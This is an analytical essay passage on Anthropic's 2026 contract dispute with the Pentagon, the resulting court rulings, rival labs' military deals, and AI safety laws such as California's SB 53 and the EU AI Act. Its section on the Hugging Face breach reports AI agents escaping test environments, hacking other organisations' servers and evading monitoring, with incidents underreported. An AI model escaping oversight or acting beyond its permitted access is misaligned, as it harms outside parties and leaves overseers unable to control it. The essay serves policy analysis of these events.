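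Anthropic gave the military more freedom than it gave its other customers. By January 2026, its terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But they had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", which involves weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use. The Pentagon had not treated the restrictions as a security problem. While they were in force, it cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting.

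In autumn 2025, the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, not only Anthropic's.

From December to March, Dario Amodei exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei defended the weapons restriction by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued mainly that AI makes possible things "that existing law was not written to address". He also offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it preferred one.

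### The deadline and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no vendor would have a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is indispensable.

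Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then issued an order to designate the company a supply chain risk. He added that no business working with the military could have "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even on projects unrelated to defence. That evening, OpenAI announced that it had agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks.

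The paperwork came afterwards, with Michael's four-page memo justifying the designation dated 2 March and formal notice reaching Anthropic on 4 March. In the memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also complained that the company had wanted a role in approving operations and had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on the morning of 4 March, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying, "I think we are very close here."

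The formal designation covered less than Hegseth's post. In Amodei (2026), *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive told customers that the designation applied only when they used Claude as a direct part of a contract with the department. Government lawyers later conceded much of this in court, including that defence contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley. By then, more than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers had contacted the company about the risk of being associated with it.

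### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. It sued in both on 9 March. In San Francisco, it challenged the designation under a procurement law that Congress passed after concerns in 2010 about attacks on military systems. In Washington, it challenged a second designation, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

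Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the government's actions on 26 March and ruled against most of them permanently on 27 August. The older law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the definition and that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from dealing with it. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had given Anthropic no chance to respond before acting.

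Lin relied heavily on the government's concessions. By August, the government no longer claimed that Anthropic could change a model after it was deployed, and it accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was that it did not trust the company. Lin pointed out that officials had not raised this doubt until the dispute became public. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier.

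The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was less sympathetic. On 8 April it refused to suspend the second designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). On 25 September, the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model doing work the department considered necessary and permitted by contract. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work (Huamani,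 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

The judges in Washington disagreed mainly about whether Anthropic's motive mattered. The 2018 act covers the risk that any person may sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that these are all hostile acts done in secret, and that a restriction written openly into a contract is neither hostile nor secret. The majority instead took "manipulate" in a neutral dictionary sense, to arrange or control something skilfully. Its concern was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, quotes this passage in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the act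 at "nefarious actors" who use deception.

Henderson has the better reading of the words, because a verb that appears alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously" is unlikely to cover ordinary licence terms. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that Congress described a different kind of threat when it wrote the law. The majority's case rests more on deference, since judges are badly placed to tell a defence secretary that he is wrong to fear a supplier will build its own policy into the next model.

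The courts also differed on free speech. Lin thought the government had retaliated against Anthropic's public criticism. The D.C. Circuit attributed the designation to the company's refusal to accept contract terms, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). A brief by FIRE (2026), a free-speech organisation, and its allies argued that the First Amendment protects Claude's safeguards themselves as design choices, a broader view than either court needed to take. If courts accepted that argument, it might protect labs from a hostile government, but labs could also use it against safety laws that set design requirements for models.

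On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. By 20 November, the court had not decided and no settlement had been announced. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. For now, Anthropic can work with civilian agencies and sell to defence contractors for their non-Pentagon business, but the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own business.

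### What "lawful use" permits

A contract that permits all lawful uses lets the customer do anything the law doesn't forbid. The developer concedes little by agreeing to this where a statute sets a clear limit, but elsewhere the only limit may be the customer's own policy, which the customer can change.

Location data is an example. In 2018, the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's long-term location records from a phone company. But data brokers also sell location data from phone apps, and federal agencies have argued that they can buy it without a warrant. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it had searched such data for Americans' movements five times in two and a half years. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate did not pass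 it.

Five searches are not mass surveillance, but there were so few partly because analysts' time is expensive. A model could go through the records of millions of people, match them with purchases and social media posts, and produce a profile of each person. Each step might be as lawful as the five searches. This was Amodei's argument, and it doesn't depend on anyone at the Pentagon having planned such a thing.

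Similarly, no federal statute requires a person to approve each strike by an autonomous weapon. The main limit is the Pentagon's own 2023 directive, which allows these weapons if they pass a senior review.

### The terms OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI said its agreement included much the same limits that Anthropic wanted, and published some of the wording. The contract allowed the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", but barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy" required human control. The first version's surveillance terms mostly listed existing laws that the Pentagon would obey.

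Critics pointed out that a ban on what is already banned adds little. On 2 March, Sam Altman announced new wording under which the models "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons". The Pentagon accepted that this covered tracking people with personal data bought from brokers. Its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use the models without a further change to the contract. Altman conceded that the hurried deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

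Google followed in late April with an agreement that, The Information reported, let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified work for any lawful government purpose. It reportedly stated that the models were not intended for mass domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful operations.

| | Anthropic's terms before the dispute | OpenAI's published terms | Google's reported terms |
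|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Many military and intelligence uses | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, consistent with applicable law | Not intended for mass surveillance without appropriate oversight |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control where law or policy requires a human | Not intended for use without appropriate human oversight |
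| Means of enforcement | The contract | The contract, OpenAI's own safeguards and its cleared staff | No veto over lawful operations |

OpenAI's amended surveillance clause is stricter than Anthropic's in one way, because it covers surveillance of individuals as well as mass surveillance. It also addresses purchased data, the gap that worried Amodei most. But the word "intentionally" leaves room for the Pentagon to collect information about Americans while looking for something else, and a lawyer could read "consistent with applicable laws" as limiting the promise to what the law already requires.

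The weapons clauses differ more. Anthropic's restriction applied regardless of Pentagon policy, while OpenAI's applies only where some rule already requires human control. OpenAI said the contract refers to the rules in force when it signed, so a less strict directive issued later would not weaken the contract. If so, the 2023 directive would continue to govern the clause, but that directive allows some autonomous weapons.

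OpenAI also argued that its limits would be easier to enforce than Anthropic's. It would run the models only in the cloud, with its own safety software and with security-cleared employees involved, so nobody could install them in a drone. This addresses a weakness in Anthropic's terms, which relied on the Pentagon to police itself. But a model in a data centre could still pick targets for a drone over a network. OpenAI also published only parts of the contract, so outsiders cannot check how the clauses work together. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that leaked on 4 March, though he was not a neutral judge, because Anthropic had just lost the business to OpenAI.

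### What the staff changed

Employees at rival labs took Anthropic's side before the deadline passed. More than 100 Google employees who worked on AI wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking him to stop any deal that would let the military use Gemini to surveil Americans or to run autonomous weapons without human oversight. Dean had just criticised mass surveillance in public.

A second letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, was open to employees of Google and OpenAI. It accused the Pentagon of trying to split the companies by making each fear that the other would give in, and urged their leaders to jointly refuse the same two uses. The competition problem has the same structure, but here a customer was deliberately playing the labs off against one another. The letter had a few hundred signatures on Friday 27 February and nearly 900 by Monday, close to 800 from Google and about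 100 from OpenAI.

OpenAI signed its agreement on the day the letter was spreading, so the signatories failed in their main aim within hours. They may have had some influence on the amendment of 2 March. But OpenAI was also losing users that weekend, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's American app chart, so pressure from customers alone could have led to the amendment. Altman said publicly that the government should not treat Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which was close to what many of his staff wanted, but this did not require OpenAI to give up anything in its own contract.

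Thirty-eight OpenAI and Google employees, including Dean, then filed a court brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic. They argued that punishing the company would "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand how AI could go wrong. Lin cited the brief when she found that the government's actions would discourage others from speaking. This was the clearest effect any of these efforts had, though it affected a court ruling rather than a contract.

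Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics and hardware, resigned on 7 March. She wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and weapons that kill without human authorisation deserved more deliberation than they had received, and that the company had announced the deal before settling its safeguards. She did not object to military work as such. OpenAI had already amended the surveillance clause by then, and there are no reports that it made further changes in response to her departure.

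The letter to Dean may have helped get the two subjects into Google's April agreement, but its signatories did not get the firm limits they had asked for. In late April, more than 600 Google employees asked Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified military work, and news of the agreement broke within about a day.

Google staff asked for less than they had in the Maven campaign of 2018, but they also achieved less. They asked the company to refuse only two uses, which another lab had already ruled out, rather than to stay out of military work. But the contract was worth more this time, Google had withdrawn its weapons pledge a year earlier, and what the government had done to Anthropic was public knowledge.

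### Who should decide

Hegseth argued that the president and the people he appoints answer to voters for how the country fights, and "unelected tech executives" do not. Soldiers also need to know that their tools will work. If ten suppliers each attached their own moral conditions, an officer planning an operation would have to consult ten sets of terms, some of them vague. The military does not ask radio manufacturers to approve the orders sent over their equipment.

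Joel Thayer, writing for a think tank close to Trump, raised a practical objection. In Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, he accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical technology reserves control over lawful uses of it. Michael described a version of this problem, saying that in a December meeting Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon could phone them for permission when it needed an exception to a restriction. Anthropic presumably meant the offer as flexibility, but a commander would have had to wait for a private company to answer.

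Anthropic's reply starts from the fact that it only declined to supply Claude for two purposes, and offered to help install a competitor's model. It didn't try to stop the Pentagon from surveilling anyone or building any weapon. An elected government gets its authority over private firms from laws, and no law obliged Anthropic to sell. Lin recognised this when she left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor but forbade it to punish Anthropic.

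This reply is much weaker if the supplier is hard to replace. The Pentagon gave itself up to six months to remove Claude, and a customer that has built its work around one product cannot just stop using it in a crisis. The same objection applies to employees who are the only ones able to do a job. By the end of April, though, the Pentagon had agreements with both OpenAI and Google for classified work, so Anthropic's refusal was no longer close to a veto.

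Anthropic's two restrictions also need different defences. Anthropic knew better than the Pentagon how often Claude makes mistakes, so it was acting as a careful manufacturer when it said Claude was not ready to run weapons. This objection would disappear if a later model were reliable enough. The surveillance restriction was more of a political judgment. Claude might be quite good at profiling millions of Americans, and the better it was, the more Anthropic would object. Expertise in AI gives a company no special right to decide how much the state should know about its citizens. But the company can decline to take part, as any person or firm can, which is roughly what Norbert Wiener claimed in 1947.

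A third group thinks Congress should set the rules for military AI, rather than Anthropic or the Pentagon. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued this in Lawfare in February, and he later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. In March, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat from Michigan, introduced a bill that would have put limits on autonomous killing and domestic surveillance into law. A statute would answer Hegseth's objection because elected legislators would have written it, and Anthropic's because the limits would no longer depend on which lab had the contract.

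Congress had years to legislate on this and didn't. Hegseth can argue that the executive may do whatever legislators have left lawful. Anthropic can argue that the lack of a law shouldn't count as permission, because nobody foresaw what AI would make possible. Hegseth's argument is plausible for autonomous weapons, which Congress has known about for more than a decade and left to the Pentagon. But Congress has never voted on whether a model may profile the whole population, and there Anthropic's argument is plausible. A new law would also need the signature of a president who had called the company proposing similar limits "radical left", or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto.

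### The price of keeping a restriction

For about two years, Anthropic's restrictions imposed a limit on the Pentagon that no statute did. Nobody outside the Pentagon can confirm that it respected them, since Anthropic could not see how Claude was used, but officials evidently thought the restrictions mattered enough to fight over. The dispute may also have made later contracts somewhat stricter. OpenAI and Google both had to address surveillance and autonomous weapons because Anthropic had made them national issues.

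If the Pentagon had only ended the relationship, Anthropic would have lost an agreement worth at most $200 million over two years. The company told the court that the full set of penalties could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", or at least ten times as much. Any company that acts on its principles may lose a customer, but only a government could impose the additional losses.

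In the earlier example of two labs, a lab gained 1 by breaking a promise and lost 3 if found out. Suppose exposure is certain, but a government fines the lab 2.5 for keeping the promise. Breaking it now gains the lab 3.5, including the avoided fine, which is more than the 3 it loses, so the lab gives in. People who expect reputation to enforce commitments generally assume that the state is neutral or helpful, but in this dispute the state opposed the commitment.

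Anthropic was well placed to resist. It gained users while the Pentagon was leaving, Lin's injunction protected most of its business from March, and investors were eager to buy its shares in November. The government also still wanted its technology. In April, officials were discussing how agencies could use Mythos, the company's new model for finding security flaws, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using it. A smaller lab, or one with a less useful model, might have signed on 26 February. Officials also have other ways to apply pressure. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks.

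The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes such resistance riskier for everyone. By Henderson's account, a contractor becomes a supply chain risk if it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. This penalises the willingness and ability to enforce that make a use restriction worth having. A lab that has no restrictions, or never intends to enforce them, would be safe. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's warning that other American firms now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

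So far, Anthropic has been able to keep its restrictions largely because of other laws. Lin relied on the First Amendment, the right to a fair procedure and the limits Congress had placed on the defence secretary's powers. A lab in a country without independent courts would not have had that protection. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would secure only its freedom to refuse, and the Pentagon could still do the same things with another developer's model.

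## Laws that build on company commitments

Anthropic went to court because the government had punished it for keeping a promise. Older laws on deception and contracts make some promises enforceable, so a lab can also be taken to court for breaking them. California, New York and the European Union now require labs to have safety frameworks, which began as voluntary commitments.

### Four ways to enforce a promise

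If a lab's published policy promises to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and the lab then releases a model without that test, four kinds of law might apply.

| Kind of law | Who can sue | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|
| A statute that makes labs follow their own frameworks | Usually a state attorney general | The lab did not do what its framework says |
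| Consumer law | The Federal Trade Commission, state officials and, in some states, people who lost money | The lab made a statement likely to mislead people about something that mattered to them |
| Securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission and investors | The lab told investors something false and important. Outside an offering document, investors must usually also prove intent or recklessness, and a loss |
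| Contract | The other party to the contract | The lab made a promise and broke it, usually at a cost to the other party |

Only the first kind of law punishes the lab for skipping the test. Consumer law punishes it only for misleading people, so the lab could avoid punishment under that law by openly dropping its promise a week before the release. Consumer law alone therefore gives a lab's lawyers a reason to advise promising as little as possible.

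Securities law also punishes false statements, but courts often excuse vague ones. In 2017, a federal appeals court rejected a suit by shareholders of Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had broken its ethics code. The court held that the code was aspirational, so publishing it did not guarantee compliance. A lab that says it "strives" to test its models would probably have the same defence.

A contract can be as precise as the parties like, but it mainly protects them. A hospital that bought the untested model could sue if its contract promised the test, but the people a pathogen might kill could not. The hospital could also waive the clause in return for a discount.

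### California's SB 53

In the opening findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature credits the major developers with making safety frameworks an industry practice but complains that their reporting is neither consistent nor sufficient. The statute covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

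A large developer must publish and follow a framework covering ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous abilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks from models it uses internally. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

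The highest penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. In early 2026, Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year, or $1 million about every 26 minutes. A lab that cared only about money would pay the penalty to avoid even a day's delay.

Legislators weakened the bill through amendments. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, late changes lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million and made developers' assessments of internal risks confidential. Legislators also dropped a requirement for outside audits starting in 2030 and removed the attorney general's power to update the rules.

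The computing threshold may be a bigger problem than the penalty. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that only three models had passed 10²⁶ operations by May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. These are outsiders' guesses, and Anthropic, which has no model among the three, evidently expects the law to apply to it, since it has published a document to comply. But because the threshold measures computing rather than danger, a lab that learns to train equally capable models with less computing could leave the law's scope just as its models become more dangerous. A state department must recommend updates to the definitions every year, beginning by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

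### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. The first version would have set a safety standard by forbidding developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Legislators removed that ban, along with mandatory audits, and adopted California's definition of a large developer. But the act requires faster incident reports than California does, and it gives oversight to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which can issue regulations.

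The EU's AI Act covers models sold in the union wherever the developer is based. Its stricter duties begin at 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the European Commission can designate smaller models it considers dangerous. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. CSIS cites estimates that about 18 models had passed the European threshold by May 2026.

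The act gives little detail on how to do these things. That detail is in the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which independent experts drafted with comments from companies and civil society. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still meet the act's duties and show the Commission how it does so. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

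| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The same | 10²⁵ operations, or designation |
| Risks | Weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes and loss of control | Much the same | These, plus harms to society such as mass manipulation |
| Outside evaluation | Optional, but developers must disclose it | The same | Required by the code, with exceptions |
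| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Within 72 hours, or 24 in an emergency | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general, with the new office overseeing developers | European Commission, through its AI Office |

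For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine is $600 million. The European Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It has been able to enforce these rules on general-purpose models since August 2026.

### Companies that write their own rules

Under all three regimes, a company writes much of the standard that officials hold it to. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that this arrangement is already failing, citing cases collected by the Midas Project, a watchdog group.

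Gallagher's most important case is Anthropic. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the statute, separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. She describes the framework as much thinner than the policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but that promise was in the voluntary policy, so the revision did not affect the framework.

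A company has good reason to write a vague framework once breaking it is illegal. In August 2025, before SB 53 applied, xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model with a dishonesty rate above 50% on an honesty test. A week later, it released a coding model with a rate of 71.9% and explained that the rule did not cover coding models. A numerical limit is easier for a prosecutor to enforce, so a company's lawyers would prefer a promise to "consider honesty when making deployment decisions". SB 53 does not set a minimum level of precision.

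Vague wording also makes breaches hard to prove. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated "High" in cybersecurity. Gallagher thinks this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model acting contrary to instructions. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, found no ambiguity. SB 53 was in force by then, so a judge could have settled the matter if the attorney general had sued. There is no report of a case over the release.

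The laws do little to stop a company from weakening its framework. In California, a developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change, and it may already be in effect when the public reads about it. The rule does prevent secret revisions and gives critics a published text to quote. New York's approach is similar.

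Europe goes further than California. Signatories of the code must record how and why they changed a framework and give the AI Office the full text within five business days. More importantly, the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk comes from the act. A lab that weakens its framework in California also weakens its legal obligations, whereas one that deletes a safeguard in Europe must still satisfy the Commission that the risk is acceptable. However, "acceptable" is a loose term, and the code lets each company define its own levels of risk in the first instance.

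### Cases after the Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach was the first serious test of these laws, and SB 53 has so far played a smaller part than older statutes.

The first suit relied on California's computer-crime law, not on any safety promise. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, filed it against OpenAI on 29 September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that the nonprofit wants a court order and that OpenAI considers the suit meritless. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the nonprofit also relies on a California law, in force since January, that bars developers from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously. But the plaintiffs may still have to prove that OpenAI "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI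 says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models in secure environments with robust monitoring, while ignoring signs that agents were escaping and breaking its own internal policies. OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

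The complaint's cover page lists the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law on public nuisances. It does not list SB 53, perhaps because that law fits the breach badly. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but only risks of mass casualties or enormous losses qualify as catastrophic. The closest provision covers models that deceive their developer to get around its monitoring, but the behaviour must also show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. So OpenAI could plausibly argue that it had no duty to report most of the 80 incidents, and Bonta needed an investigation to learn how many there had been.

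Bonta seeks small penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000. If it instead counted every person whom OpenAI misled, the total would be far higher. Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the practices and to change how it tests models. A court order on testing could matter more than the money, because a judge could then enforce safeguards that OpenAI now maintains voluntarily.

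In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman said the suit singled the company out over a challenge every major lab has identified. He pointed to the technical reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has added since the breach. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, lists earlier targets named in the complaint, including a software repository and the Wikimedia Foundation. If the state proves that OpenAI knew about them, the company will find it hard to call the July attack unforeseeable.

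Four days before Bonta sued, four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, filed a broader case. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want a court to halt further development. The groups face two difficulties that Bonta doesn't. Private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property themselves, although California's Supreme Court has allowed organisations to count staff time diverted to fighting the practice as a loss. A judge would also have to be willing to stop an entire industry under a general law on business practices.

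Other states are using consumer law against OpenAI over what ChatGPT tells its users. Florida sued in June, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). By November, at least eight states had sued. These cases concern a product that people use. Consumer law is less suited to cases where a lab's experiment harms a company that was never its customer.

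The EU's AI Office was already questioning OpenAI and Anthropic in October. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagreed over whether the AI Act applied. The act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the agents belonged to experimental models. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that a test stops being laboratory work when it reaches other people's servers. OpenAI would reply that it never meant the test to leave the laboratory. If OpenAI won, the act would have little force at the stage when the worst failures of 2026 happened.

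By 6 December, the Commission was assessing both companies' replies and could open formal investigations within weeks, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission had not fined any lab over the incidents, and no American court had ruled on them.

### Federal control over releases

Congress has passed no equivalent of SB 53, and the Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI themselves. In December 2025, Trump created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override many of them. A bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general had opposed an earlier attempt (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). A federal statute could displace SB 53, but an executive order alone cannot.

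The Trump administration became more interested in safety after Anthropic gave a limited group access to Mythos in April 2026. The model could find thousands of flaws in major operating systems without human help. Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic advisers, said the White House was considering a process for releasing such models only after they had "been proven safe". The executive order Trump signed in June was much weaker. It called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement.

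On 12 June, however, the government used export controls to bar people who were not US citizens from Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users, presumably because it could not check every user's citizenship, and restored them on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

An October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that these measures amount to licensing in practice. The argument is persuasive for the most capable models, because a lab that has seen a competitor lose its best product for almost three weeks will want to know that officials don't object before it launches its own. But the government has not required permission for every release, and a lab that ignored a request would not have broken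 any licensing law.

A licensing statute would specify what a lab must prove, how long officials have to decide and where the lab can appeal. The June measures specified none of this, and in November the administration was still refusing to release information about how its testing framework works. The public therefore cannot tell whether a model reached the market because it was safe or because its developer was on good terms with the White House. The arrangement shows that a government can delay a dangerous model within days, but it gives labs much less reason to trust that the next delay will be based on danger.

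### The case against relying on law

Laws take a long time to pass and enforce. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. The EU adopted its act in 2024 but could not enforce the duties on frontier models until two years later. Technology can overtake a law's details in that time, and the 10²⁶ threshold dates back to an executive order that President Biden issued in 2023. Companies react faster. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI slowed its own training within a month, while California took almost four months to file a complaint that may take years to resolve. But OpenAI also had the first chance to prevent the breach, when employees warned about monitoring, and a monitoring rule already in force would have helped at that point, however long it had taken to pass.

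Governments are also short of expertise. The policy analyst Dean Ball defends SB 53 for this reason, arguing that legislators who don't know the best safety practices are right not to prescribe them. He has a point, since any test written into law in 2023 would be useless now. But part of the problem is that governments lack access to the labs. According to California's complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted documents. An agency with the right to inspect labs and the money to hire people who have worked in them would know much more than Bonta's lawyers did in November. Governments can also draw on outside experts, as with the European code, where Yoshua Bengio led part of the drafting.

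Regulatory capture is the best-supported worry about these laws. Mandatory audits disappeared from both the California and New York bills amid industry opposition, and California's penalties fell by 90%. CSIS finds that the heavier state proposals failed while modest ones that matched existing industry practice became law, and that largely the same companies advised legislators everywhere. Such influence is a good reason not to expect too much from these laws, but it hardly supports voluntary commitments, because companies write those themselves. A weak law can still do harm if it blocks a stronger one. California's SB 53, for example, forbids cities in the state to regulate catastrophic risk from frontier developers.

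Fears of burdening small firms have shaped these laws, which have had less effect on the firms themselves. SB 53 exempts start-ups with revenue under $500 million from most of its requirements, and the large labs were already writing frameworks before anyone required them. The drawback of the exemption is that a model that is cheap to train can also be dangerous. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained its R1 model for about $6 million. Michigan legislators have considered a bill with a much lower cost threshold, while the EU lets officials designate particular small models for regulation, which burdens fewer companies but gives officials more discretion.

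Officials could still use their powers arbitrarily. In the best examples, the June export order and the Pentagon's attempt to punish Anthropic, they used broad powers that Congress had granted for other purposes rather than a law on AI safety, so declining to regulate AI did not protect the company. The two courts that heard Anthropic's challenges disagreed partly because one statute defined a supply chain risk more narrowly than the other. A lab that fears arbitrary treatment is safer under a precise law with a right of appeal than if everything is left to executive discretion.

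### Licensed private auditors

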